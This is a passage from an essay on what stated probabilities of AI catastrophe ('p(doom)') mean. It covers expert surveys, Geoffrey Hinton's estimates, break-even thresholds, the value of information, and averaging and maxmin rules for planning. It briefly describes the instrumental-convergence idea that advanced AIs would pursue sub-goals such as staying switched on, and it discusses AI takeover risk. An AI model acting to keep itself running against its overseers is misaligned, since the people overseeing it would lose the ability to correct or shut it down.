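Other people have never come across the evidence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they read more, or perhaps they don't read about the risk because they already find it implausible. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so the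 percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Still, when an AI researcher's figure hasn't changed in ten years, it's worth finding out which arguments they have heard.

### How the wording of the question affects the answer

A figure can also change with how the question is asked. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Participants received background material, including any earlier expert estimates, and debated the questions. In their final answers after the debates, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

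The researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of low-probability events, then asked for odds instead of percentages. The estimates were about a million times lower, a drop equivalent to going from 5% to one in 20 million.

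The format and the examples changed at the same time, so it isn't clear which mattered more. A request for a percentage may lead people to pick a whole number between 1 and 99. But the tiny answers can't be taken as what the graduates really believed, since examples of rare events can lower an estimate just as a percentage box can raise it. People who have thought about AI risk for years may also give steadier estimates than the public.

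Many of the graduates probably had no figure in mind until they took the survey. A figure improvised that way is hardly a credence, and it isn't a working number either, because nobody is using it to plan anything. A listener can often detect an improvised figure by asking again an hour later, "one in how many?" Someone with a settled figure of 10% will say one in ten whether they believe it or only plan with it, so the question can't distinguish a credence from a working number.

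### Other decisions, and erring on one side

If the speaker uses the same 10% for her pension, her choice of job and her conversation, she may believe it, since belief doesn't vary with context. But a sensible planner would also use a working number that widely, to keep decisions such as those about the bonus and the Saturdays consistent. A better test is what she says when nothing depends on the answer, such as when a friend asks out of curiosity. If she then says "honestly, anywhere from 3% to 40%", the 10% was a working number.

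Inferring a figure from what people do or recommend is riskier. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still worth some attention. But someone who knew only that an expert thought researchers should be concerned could easily overestimate the probability that expert would give.

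The last question is whether the speaker chose the figure to be on the safe side. People don't always know, so it helps to ask: "If overestimating the danger were the worse mistake, would you have given me a lower number?" The building owner would immediately say yes. A person reporting a credence should say no, although she might add that she rounded 8% up to 10% because it was easier to say.

Caution can also lead people to state a lower figure than they believe. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound reasonable. He said he heard the same people express fear in private. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 quoted him in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He is one witness, and he was leaving in protest, but the incentive he describes is plausible, so a low public figure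 may be as carefully chosen as a high one.

### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies modern AI. In June 2024 he took questions in a recorded session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. He said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%, and added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He said a plausible figure "that takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was more like 10% to 20%.

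On one reading, 10% to 20% was Hinton's credence. People who discuss AI risk often distinguish a private impression, which is what someone makes of the arguments on their own, from an all-things-considered credence, which also takes into account that other people have studied the same arguments and disagree. If several colleagues who know as much as Hinton think the danger is smaller, their opinions are evidence too, because he may have made a mistake that they avoided, and he can't rule that out by rechecking his own reasoning.

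The simplest way to combine opinions is a weighted average. Say Hinton's own impression was 50% and his colleagues' average was 5%. If he gave his own opinion a third of the weight, he would get 20%, and if he gave it a ninth, 10%. Giving himself so little weight is modest for someone of his standing, but it isn't unreasonable on a question where he thinks nobody has a good method. He would then bet at 10% to 20%, while 50% would be his estimate if he had never spoken to anyone else.

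But people don't always defer because of the evidence. Alexander mostly adopts the forecasts of a research group, the AI Futures Project, on when powerful AI will arrive. He sides with the member who predicts later dates, partly, he admits, "for cowardly Outside View reasons", by which he roughly means giving weight to what other smart people think even when his own reasoning points elsewhere. If someone defers to avoid looking foolish, and would return to their own figure in private, they have accepted the common figure without believing it.

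Deference also makes published figures harder to combine. If ten researchers with very different private impressions all defer to each other and end up saying 14%, a newcomer might take this for ten separate findings in close agreement. To avoid that, speakers would have to give both their private impression and the figure they reach by deferring, as Hinton did on that occasion.

On a second reading, Hinton still believed that the risk was above 50% and accepted 10% to 20% for reasoning with other people. "I actually think" supports this, since a man who had fully deferred would more naturally say "left to myself, I'd think". A low figure is also useful in argument. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive had attacked his predictions, Hinton told the Guardian that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance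 of crashing. Anyone persuaded by this at 10% should also be persuaded at 50%, so using the lower figure doesn't weaken his case. But accepting a figure means reasoning and acting on it, and in the METR recording Hinton mentions only what he says to people.

A third possibility is that he chose the figure for its effect on the public. His later remarks fit this best. According to TechSpot, he said in 2025 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AIs would take over, "but that's just a wild guess". In the Guardian interview he said that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He explained that he gave a number to show that the risk is serious, though nobody knows how serious (凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026).

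The events and dates attached to Hinton's figures also suggest that they aren't a carefully maintained forecast. In an early interview, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, Hinton laughed off a request for a number and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent". In 2023, 凤凰网 reports, he gave about 10% for catastrophic consequences for humanity. In 2025 his 10% to 20% was for a takeover, and Constantin gives the same range for AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. A takeover need not kill everyone, so one would expect a lower figure for extinction.

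Meanwhile, he said on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less. This shorter timeline should raise his estimate of the chance of catastrophe within a few decades, unless he has also become more hopeful about controlling AI.

凤凰网 reports that in the same interview he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. He added that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate, and that it would be silly to put it as low as 1%. This is close to the position of the planner, who accepts a wide range with a lower limit and uses a convenient figure within it.

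The 2024 remark is best read as an all-things-considered credence, because he said it took other people's opinions into account. By 2026 he seems to use similar numbers mainly as a warning. The two uses are compatible, and he may never have had a reason to separate them.

An interviewer could tell whether his figure is a credence, a warning or a shared premise by asking what he would say if everyone he knew went up to 40% tomorrow. If it is a credence and he defers to theirs, it should rise at once. If he means it as a warning, he could keep it at 10% to 20%, which would still be enough to keep people off the bus. If it is a premise he shares with colleagues for discussion, it would probably rise too, so the interviewer would then need to ask what figure he uses for something that concerns nobody else, such as his own savings.

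### Where the questions run out

Sometimes the two figures are the same. If the planner's credence were 10% and she also planned on 10%, she would give the same answer to the questions about bets, friends and other decisions. The difference would appear only if she had a practical reason to plan on a number other than her credence, and that might never happen.

A belief doesn't necessarily deserve more trust than a working number. Someone may sincerely believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe because of a film, while a committee that chose 10% for its budget may have studied the research thoroughly.

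All five questions also depend on the speaker's word. She may have forgotten where the figure came from, and after a year of planning on 10% she may say "I think it's 10%" out of habit. If someone has just attacked the figure, she has a motive to call it only a working number, even if she believed it. Something she wrote earlier is better evidence than her answer under challenge. If her notes from last spring read "10%, for the savings decision; real view 3% to 40%", they mostly settle that 10% was a working number.

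## Deciding whether to use a working number

The planner's note about her savings is most useful if she writes down her real range before her working number. With the range on paper, she can check whether she would decide differently at 3% than at 40%. Often she wouldn't, and then she can decide without choosing a number.

### Writing down the range

People who work out an exact figure don't always trust it. In *p(doom)*, Gary Marcus quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who told an audience that she had put the overall probability of doom at 19% that morning but might change it the next day. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises most people to give a range between two percentages. It also recommends percentages over phrases like "very unlikely", which mean different things to different people.

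People asked for a probability usually give one number, which can make it hard to find the ends of the range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. A player has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, she might say one in three, the proportion among the sides she has seen. But any of the three unseen sides could also have a star, so her evidence is compatible with anything from one in six to four in six.

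Lohn calls the lower figure "Belief" and the upper one "Plausibility". Suppose the planner assigns a weight of 0.03 to the evidence for a catastrophe, 0.60 to the evidence against, and the remaining 0.37 to ignorance. Her Belief is then 3%, and her Plausibility is 40%, which is 100% minus the 60% assigned to the evidence against.

"Belief" is a technical term here for how far the evidence positively supports a claim. A Belief of 3% means the planner's evidence positively supports no more than that, not that she thinks the chance is 3%, so a newspaper that reported "her belief in AI doom is just 3%" would mislead its readers. "Plausibility" can mislead in the other direction. A large Plausibility figure is not in itself a reason for alarm, because a person who knows nothing about a subject has to give every claim about it a Plausibility of 100%, including the claim that all will be well. Lohn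 notes that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures, which could motivate more aggressive policies.

Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always bounds on a probability, especially when they combine the views of experts who disagree. He takes two experts who put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent evidence against catastrophe, one standard method gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%. That is lower than either expert's figure, because the method treats the experts as independent sources whose evidence is mostly against catastrophe. But if the 85% and 80% represent pure ignorance, the same method gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming. The planner would do better to answer Lohn's questions herself, or put them to one expert at a time,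 than to merge different experts' answers.

The questions can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn considers a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He calculates a probability from a person's answers by dividing the weight of the evidence for catastrophe by the total weight of the evidence for and against it. On this formula, both groups could have a Belief of just 0.05%. They would then agree that there is little evidence for catastrophe, but disagree about how much there is against it. The formula would give the planner a probability just under 5%, but to use it she would have to assume, without any particular reason, that what she doesn't know resembles what she does, like the player who assumes that the hidden sides of the die resemble the visible ones.

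The planner's range also has to be for the probability of catastrophe if she doesn't act, because she is using it to decide whether to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks catastrophe is close to certain by default, complains in the LessWrong post that a bare p(doom) leaves out what anybody does about the danger. How the planner spends her Saturdays makes almost no difference to the probability. But a government considering a ban on advanced AI might face very different probabilities with and without the ban, and a minister's overall figure would already include a guess about whether the ban will happen.

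### The break-even probability

Aryeh Englander, then writing a doctoral dissertation on how to estimate these risks, told Marcus that people care about p(doom) only because it bears on particular decisions. In a comment under the essay, he recommended working out the thresholds at which a decision would change. If someone would do the same thing at every probability from 10% to 90%, and is confident that the probability lies in that range, they don't need a more precise estimate.

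Englander looks for thresholds before he estimates the range. The planner has a reason to estimate the range first. If she already knows that any figure above 8% will mean giving up a year of weekends, she may be tempted to end her range at 7%.

The threshold for a simple decision is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if she does nothing, and *L* the loss if it happens. An action costs *C* and cuts the risk by a fraction *r*. Without the action, her expected loss is *pL*. With it, she expects to lose (1 − *r*)*pL* and also pays *C*. The action is therefore worth taking when *rpL* is greater than *C*, or

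*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

The planner's volunteering fits this formula. It was worth 100 points if a catastrophe was otherwise coming, which could represent a 5% cut in the risk of losing 2,000 points. Realistically, *r* would be far smaller than 5% and *L* far larger than 2,000 points, but only their product matters here.

Suppose the project offers her a choice of two roles that would do equal good. The easier one takes two months of Saturdays, a loss of 1 point for her. The harder one takes a year of Saturdays and some of her evenings, a loss of 8 points. The table shows her expected gain from each.

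| Probability of catastrophe | Easier role (costs 1) | Harder role (costs 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +2 | −5 |
| 5% | +4 | −3 |
| 10% | +9 | +2 |
| 20% | +19 | +12 |
| 40% | +39 | +32 |

The easier role has a break-even probability of 1%, which is below her whole range, so she should take it whether she plans on 3%, 10% or 40%. If only the harder role is on offer, the break-even probability is 8%, and her decision depends on which figure she uses. She would decline the role if she planned on 5% and accept it if she planned on 10%.

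*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which rose from about 5% to over 10%. His main conclusion, that the risk is disturbingly large, would have been the same at either figure, and the writer couldn't tell whether the change affected any of Carlsmith's recommendations. A move from 5% to 10% would reverse someone's decision about the harder role but not about the easier one.

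The break-even probability is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If the planner's help would cut the risk by 0.5% rather than 5%, the harder role breaks even at 80%, which is above every figure in her range, so she should decline it. She may learn more by asking the project what its volunteers achieve than by reading another argument about how large the danger is.

### What further inquiry is worth

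When the break-even probability falls inside the range, Englander recommends asking whether more analysis would be worth the time and money. The answer depends on the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before they choose.

If the planner gives equal weight to the five figures in the table and takes the harder role without learning more, her average gain is (−5 − 3 + 2 + 12 + 32)/5, or 7.6 points. If she could first learn which of the five a faultless review of the evidence would support, she would decline at 3% and 5% and accept at the rest, for an average of (0 + 0 + 2 + 12 + 32)/5, or 9.2 points. So perfect information about the figure is worth 1.6 points to her.

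She values a year of Saturdays at 6 points, so 1.6 points is about fourteen Saturdays. Reading can't give her perfect information, but suppose four Saturdays in a library would have an even chance of settling the figure and would otherwise leave her where she started. The reading would be worth 0.8 points and the Saturdays less than 0.5, so she should do it before she adopts a working number. If she had been offered the easier role, the reading would be worth nothing, because she would accept the role whatever she found.

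The equal weights are only a working assumption. If the planner thought the five figures equally likely to be right, she would have an exact credence of 15.6% and could use that. She can check how much the assumption matters by trying other weights. An inquiry is worth at most about 4.3 points, which happens when she puts roughly 86% of the weight on 3% and the rest on 40%. An inquiry that would take more than 37 Saturdays is therefore not worth starting, whatever weights she prefers.

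She might also be able to postpone the choice. If the project lets volunteers leave after two months, she can start the harder role and keep reading. The forum question describes a model of AI risk that leads to similar advice for donors. Instead of preparing for a medium level of risk, they would prepare one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which world they are in.

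Information is worth more to people with larger decisions to make. In a comment on *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, Carl Shulman, who researches how to rank such risks, said he would happily take robust and broadly credible values for these probabilities over billions of dollars for reducing the risk. Broad credibility matters because much of the benefit would come from companies and governments acting on the same figure, and a figure that convinced only Shulman would be worth far less.

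### Does anything from 10% to 90% call for the same action?

In the post that Shulman was answering, the blogger harsimony argues that the exact figure hardly matters. On this view, even a 1% chance of catastrophe this century would make AI the most important existential risk, since nuclear war and pandemics seem less likely than that to end civilisation. The list of worthwhile safety projects also wouldn't change much between 1% and 99%, because people should try as many things as possible, and quickly. A more cautious version, common in arguments about AI, is that anything from 10% to 90% calls for the same action. If that is right, few people need a working number, because few decisions depend on which figure they use.

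The best support for this comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In *Success without dignity*, he writes that humanity is in the middle zone of the "logistic success curve", where extra effort is most valuable, rather than at the bottom. A logistic curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in between. If effort moves the world along such a curve, a small amount of extra effort changes the probability of catastrophe, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

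Imagine a project that would prevent an expected loss of 50 points if the risk is 50%. On this curve, it would prevent a loss of about 18 points at 10% or 90%, and about 2 points at 1% or 99%. If the project costs 10 points, it is worth doing anywhere from 10% to 90%, but not at 1% or 99%. So the cautious version is right about this project and harsimony's is not. But if the project costs 30 points, it is worth doing only between about 18% and 82%, and the cautious version fails as well. At 90% the danger is greater, but the project does too little to change the outcome. (The break-even formula would miss this if the planner assumed that *r* was the same at every level of risk.)

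The size of the risk of AI catastrophe affects how much effort a charity, a researcher or a government can reasonably put into preventing it, because they could put the same effort into something else. One reader of harsimony's post compares humanity to someone in a car whose brakes have failed, rolling towards a cliff. The driver should try everything and needs to know only that the fall is likely enough to worry about, but the driver also has no better use for the next minute.

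The claim also fails when there is a drastic option as well as a modest one. Suppose a package of modest safety measures means a loss of 20 points and cuts the risk by 20%, while an international moratorium means a loss of 320 and cuts it by 70%. A catastrophe would still be a loss of 2,000, and a government can choose only one option. The package is better than doing nothing at any probability above 5%, so it passes at every probability from 10% to 90%. But the moratorium is better than the package once the probability is above 30%, which a government would miss if it compared the package only with doing nothing.

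The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar distinction in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger. The book in the title argues that building superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that governments must halt its development. MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is roughly 1% to 40%, and that the right response is "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many measures that each help a bit. He accepts that someone could consistently put the risk at 10% and think only a moratorium would reduce it, though he knows nobody who does. So the disagreement is also about *r*, since people who expect the modest measures to achieve almost nothing will favour a moratorium at a much lower probability.

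Bensinger and MacAskill still agree on many things, including that the ability to slow AI down would be valuable. Bensinger says agreement on points like this matters far more to him than whether the risk is 20% to 50% or worse. The claim about 10% to 90% may well be true for measures like this.

A working number is least reliable for deciding on actions that could themselves increase the danger. Shulman gives the example of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A company might race because it fears what a rival would do with AGI. Suppose racing raises the chance of an accidental catastrophe from *p* to 1.5*p* but removes an 8% chance that the rival does equally lasting harm. Racing is then safer only if *p* is below 16%, so the company should race if *p* is 12% but hold back if it is 20%.

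Other people would put the threshold elsewhere. One person who answered *Quick polls on AGI doom* said that developing AGI becomes unacceptable only at a P(doom) of 80%. This person argued that AGI would probably help to solve problems like poverty and ageing even if humans lost control, and that a pause might become permanent. Someone with that threshold would allow development at a P(doom) of 70% but oppose it at 90%.

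Private decisions can also have thresholds in the middle, as the planner's bonus does at one in three. Anyone who claims that every figure from 10% to 90% calls for the same action has to name the action, and for many actions the claim will be false.

### Reasons for settling on a figure

If the break-even probability is inside the planner's range and more reading wouldn't help, she still needs a reason to settle on one figure. Bratman listed several practical reasons for acceptance: simplicity, one kind of error being worse than another, coordination, the need to assume something in order to plan, and loyalty to a friend. All but the last might apply to a probability of AI catastrophe.

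Simplicity is a good reason to use a working number when the simpler calculation gives the same answer, as it does for the hiker who rounds her chance of rain to 50%. The planner can check this by doing the calculation at both ends of her range. For the easier role, the answer is the same at 3% and at 40%, so she can safely use 10%. But the check covers only that decision. If she gets used to 10% and applies it to the harder role, her answer will depend on the figure, and simplicity is no reason to choose 10% over 5%, which is just as simple.

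She can have a reason to prefer some figures to others if one mistake would be worse than the other. If she wrongly takes the harder role, she loses at most 5 points in expectation, whereas if she wrongly declines it, she could miss an expected gain of 32. That favours planning on a figure above 8%. Her evidence leaves both 5% and 10% open, so she isn't inflating an estimate by doing this.

In public decisions, it is harder to say which mistake is worse. MacAskill worries that people who overestimate the risk may neglect easy improvements or give up altogether. They may also accept so much centralisation of AI development that a takeover by humans becomes more likely. He describes talking to someone who took the risk very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person equated "AI safety" with stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and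 was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky was a big factor. One conversation is weak evidence, but it shows why caution doesn't automatically favour a high figure.

The need for some assumption is the weakest of these reasons. Hardly anyone needs a probability of AI catastrophe as Bratman's soldier needs to assume he will survive the day. A safety researcher may have to assume that her problem has a solution, since otherwise there would be nothing to work on. But she is assuming an outcome rather than a probability, and she can do so even if she thinks a solution unlikely. Someone whose spreadsheet needs a probability can try 3% and then 40% and compare the results without accepting either number.

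### Coordination and "believing in"

Coordination is a better reason, provided that the group needs a common figure. The three trustees have credences of 2%, 5% and 30%. If a proposal is worth funding at any probability above 1%, they all support it already. If the threshold is 8%, they disagree, and adopting a shared figure of 10% means funding the proposal even though two of the three would decline it on their own figures. Those two may have good reasons to go along, but they should know that agreeing to the 10% also means agreeing to the proposal.

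In *Believing In*, Anna Salamon (2024) describes how people can share a premise like this without believing it. She helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. At an early test session, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". She thought they had misunderstood what beliefs are, but later decided that they were doing something other than predicting, and that it was useful in its own right.

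In her account, a belief is like a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect. To "believe in" something is more like backing a project on a crowdfunding site, where each person's support makes the project more likely to succeed. Someone who says "I believe in this bakery" is putting effort into it and expects that effort to pay off. They can be deeply committed and still not be very surprised if the bakery fails.

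Salamon's clearest example is writing a difficult email. She might "believe in" finishing it in three hours while expecting it to take longer. The printer may break, or she may get confused halfway through. The three-hour target is a poor forecast, but it helps her decide how long to spend looking for a word and whether a clumsy paragraph is good enough. If she planned on the ten hours it might take on average, she could waste much of the morning on one sentence.

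She extends this to groups, suggesting that people working on something complicated together may do better if they all act on the same "as if" beliefs, even when these differ from what each of them thinks. The trustees' 10% is a premise of this kind. They "believe in" their joint programme of grants, not in a catastrophe, which none of them wants to bring about. The 10% is one of the assumptions that lets them run the programme.

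Salamon found it hard to keep her targets separate from her predictions. She learned to do so partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying her hardest to win while knowing she probably wouldn't. She says she would like to know how well this works in teams. There is therefore little evidence that three trustees could share a figure for years without coming to believe it.

She also distinguishes "believing in" from deception by asking whether the statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see the reasoning that produced it. Suppose the trustees tell their staff, "We couldn't agree on the risk, so we're budgeting on 10%." The staff can see where the figure came from and still use it to write the budget. Now suppose the charity's director tells donors that the risk is 10% because donors give more at 10% than at 3%. If the donors knew this, the figure would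 lose its effect on them, so the director is deceiving them, even though 10% lies within the range that experts give.

The test doesn't show whether a shared figure is wise. The trustees could be completely open about a figure of 90% and still waste the charity's money.

### When not to use a working number

Some decisions are too large to rest on a figure adopted for convenience. The planner can use 10% to decide how she spends her Saturdays, because she would bear most of the consequences herself and can change her mind in the spring. But if a minister has a range of 3% to 40% and a moratorium is the better policy above 30%, planning on 10% would amount to rejecting the moratorium, and planning on 35% would amount to adopting it. The minister still has to decide, perhaps without time for more research. It would be more honest to show the range and the threshold, and to say which mistake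 the government would rather risk. Other people could then object to that judgement, which they can't easily do if all they see is "10%".

A working number is also inappropriate when finding out more would be easy. If four Saturdays of reading would help the planner enough to justify the time, she should do the reading before settling on 10%. The same goes for an hour on the phone with someone who knows what the project's volunteers achieve. An urgent decision is different, because the harm from delay may outweigh the value of the information.

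Comfort is not a good reason to accept a figure. Someone who plans on 3% because 20% keeps them awake will turn down precautions they would otherwise think worth taking, and the danger will be no smaller. If thinking about AI catastrophe makes a person miserable and they have already made the decisions that depend on it, they can stop thinking about it without adopting a lower number.

Group loyalty is harder to recognise because it looks like coordination. Marcus recalls a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). Yudkowsky complains that the number works socially as a kind of astrological sign. A guest at such a workshop might say 20% because most people there seem to say something like it, and then start planning on 20% to be consistent. It helps to ask whether the guest would still use the figure if nobody else knew. A trustee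 drawing up the budget alone at home would still use 10%, because the other two trustees are working from the same premise and their sums have to match. The guest has no joint task that depends on the 20%, and so has no use for it in private.

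## Choosing the number

The planner wrote down 10% because it was a convenient figure inside her range. It is also the median of the five figures she weights equally: 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Their average is 15.6%. Other common rules would give her 20%, or different figures for different options, such as 40% for one and 3% for another. Each rule suits some decisions and misleads in others, so she has to look at the decision before she picks a rule.

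### The average

She multiplies each figure by its weight and adds up the results. With weights of one fifth, the average is (3 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 40)/5, or 15.6%.

The reason for using 15.6% is that it gives the same result as averaging her gains over all five figures. At a probability of catastrophe *p*, the harder volunteering role gains her 100*p* − 8 points, which is 7.6 points at 15.6% and also 7.6 points on average over the five figures. The two methods agree whenever each extra percentage point of risk changes the value of an option by the same amount. For a choice like that, anyone willing to give the weights needs a special reason to plan on anything other than the weighted average.

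The planner would make the same two decisions at 15.6% as at 10%: save her bonus and volunteer. But if taking a role meant losing 12 points, she would turn it down at 10%, although at 15.6% it has an expected net gain of 3.6 points.

People sometimes prefer the median or the geometric mean because a few high figures can pull up the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the planner's five figures (the fifth root of their product) is 10.4%, but this is the wrong figure for a bet. If there were 500 planets, a hundred at each of her five levels of risk, then on average 3 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 78 of them would have a catastrophe. That is 15.6% of the planets, while someone who bet at 10.4% would expect only 52 catastrophes.

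The choice of average can matter a great deal. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that the spread of possible risks is at least as important as the central estimate. Most models of AI catastrophe have several steps that must all happen, which makes low-risk worlds more common than high-risk ones. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. It is below 10% in three cases out of four, and the geometric mean is 9%, but the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 25%.

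Bates's headline figure for out-of-control AI in *Dissolving AI Risk* is a geometric mean of about 1.6%. The essay acknowledges that people could dispute whether this gives fair betting odds, and it is in fact too low. According to a reader's comment on the essay, the results include a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% of 35%, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

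One weakness of the average is that "equal weight" depends on how the planner divides up her range. If she spread her confidence evenly over every percentage point from 3% to 40%, the average would be 21.5%. If she instead gave each doubling the same weight, so that 5% to 10% counted as much as 10% to 20%, it would be 14.3%. If her decision depends on which average she uses, and she has no reason to prefer one way of spreading the weight, she doesn't really have weights to average.

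The average risk can also mislead when the value of an action doesn't rise in proportion to the risk. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, a project that prevents a loss of 50 points at a risk of 50% prevents a loss of 200*p*(1 − *p*) points at a risk of *p*. That is 26.3 points at the average risk of 15.6%, but the average over the five figures is only 22.7, because the project prevents less than four times as much at 40% as at 10%. If the project costs 25 points, a planner who used the average risk would wrongly approve it. She should work out the value at each figure and average the values.

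### Leaning to the safe side

Sometimes we have to decide how much to prepare, and preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a gift shop has to order dated silver ornaments in July to sell at Christmas. Each costs $55 and sells for $80, and the shop clears any leftovers in January at $40. The shop misses $25 in profit for each ornament it is short and loses $15 on each one left over.

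The rule is to divide the cost of being short by the sum of the two costs, which gives 25/40, or 62.5%, and to order the smallest quantity that has at least that probability of covering demand. The shop expects to sell 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments, with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%. Six ornaments have a 45% chance of being enough and seven have a 75% chance, so the shop should order seven. Its expected profit is then $149, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight.

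A budget for AI risk can have the same structure. Suppose a government agency must now hire teams to inspect AI companies. Next year a commission will publish an official estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the law will require one team for each percentage point. The agency thinks the commission is equally likely to say 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%. An unneeded team costs 1 unit, while a missing one costs 4, because the agency will have to recruit in a hurry.

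The ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so the agency should plan on the 80th percentile of its figures, which is 20%. Its expected loss from mistakes is 34.4 units with 10 teams, 28.4 with 16 (roughly the average), and 24.4 with 20.

Planning on 40% would also cost 24.4, as would any figure in between. Each team beyond 20 has a one in five chance of saving 4 units and a four in five chance of wasting 1, so the agency breaks even on average. If shortages cost five times as much as surpluses, 40% would be the best figure; if they cost three times as much, 20% would be. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the agency should plan on the median, 10%. The planner's own figure would therefore be right for a budget of this kind, but she doesn't have one.

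This rule assumes that a shortage of 20 teams is twice as bad as a shortage of 10. If the agency could cope with a small shortage but would collapse under a large one, it should hire more teams than the rule gives. The rule also works only if something later shows how much preparation was required, as Christmas does for the gift shop and the commission does for the agency, but whether a catastrophe happens can't show that.

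A more common mistake is to use a safe-side figure for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the planner is considering a role that would set her back 18 points in any case and gain her 100 if a catastrophe is otherwise coming. At 15.6% she should decline, since accepting would lose her 2.4 points on average. If she used the agency's 20%, she would accept. The agency raised its figure to guard against a shortage, which is a risk she doesn't face. Her 100 points already include what she would lose by declining.

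### The worst case in the range

The average and the safe-side rule both need weights. Someone who can't assign any could follow the cautious rule that Elga conceded and judge each option by the worst figure in the range.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They began with another of Ellsberg's experiments, in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100, and many people prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person has too little information to settle on one probability, so she considers a set of them and, because she dislikes uncertainty, values each bet at its lowest expected value in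 the set.

The value of an option *f* is the minimum of E*ₚ*(*f*), its expected value calculated with probability *p*, over all the probabilities *p* in the set. The person picks the option with the highest minimum. If she thinks the share of black balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, she values a bet on either black or red from that urn at $30, and either bet on the known urn at $50.

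Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people choose in this way if and only if their preferences meet certain conditions. Most of these are familiar, such as ranking all the options consistently, but two are more distinctive. The first is that mixing two options with the same sure thing doesn't change which one the person prefers. The second is that if she is indifferent between two gambles, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For instance, half a bet on black plus half a bet on red pays $50 whatever happens, and she prefers that to a whole bet she values at $30. Someone who finds these conditions reasonable has a reason other than pessimism to use the rule.

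But the rule often fails to provide a working number. In the unknown urn, the worst figure for a bet on black is 30% black, and the worst for a bet on red is 70% black. The same can happen with AI. Suppose a government that fears a hostile rival must choose between building a powerful AI and delaying. If the AI can be controlled, building it is worth 100, while delaying is worth 50 because the rival builds one first. If it can't be controlled, building it leads to a catastrophe, worth 0, while delaying is worth 90 because early failures frighten the rival into stopping too.

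| | At a 3% risk | At a 40% risk | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 97 | 60 | 60 |
| Delay | 51.2 | 66 | 51.2 |

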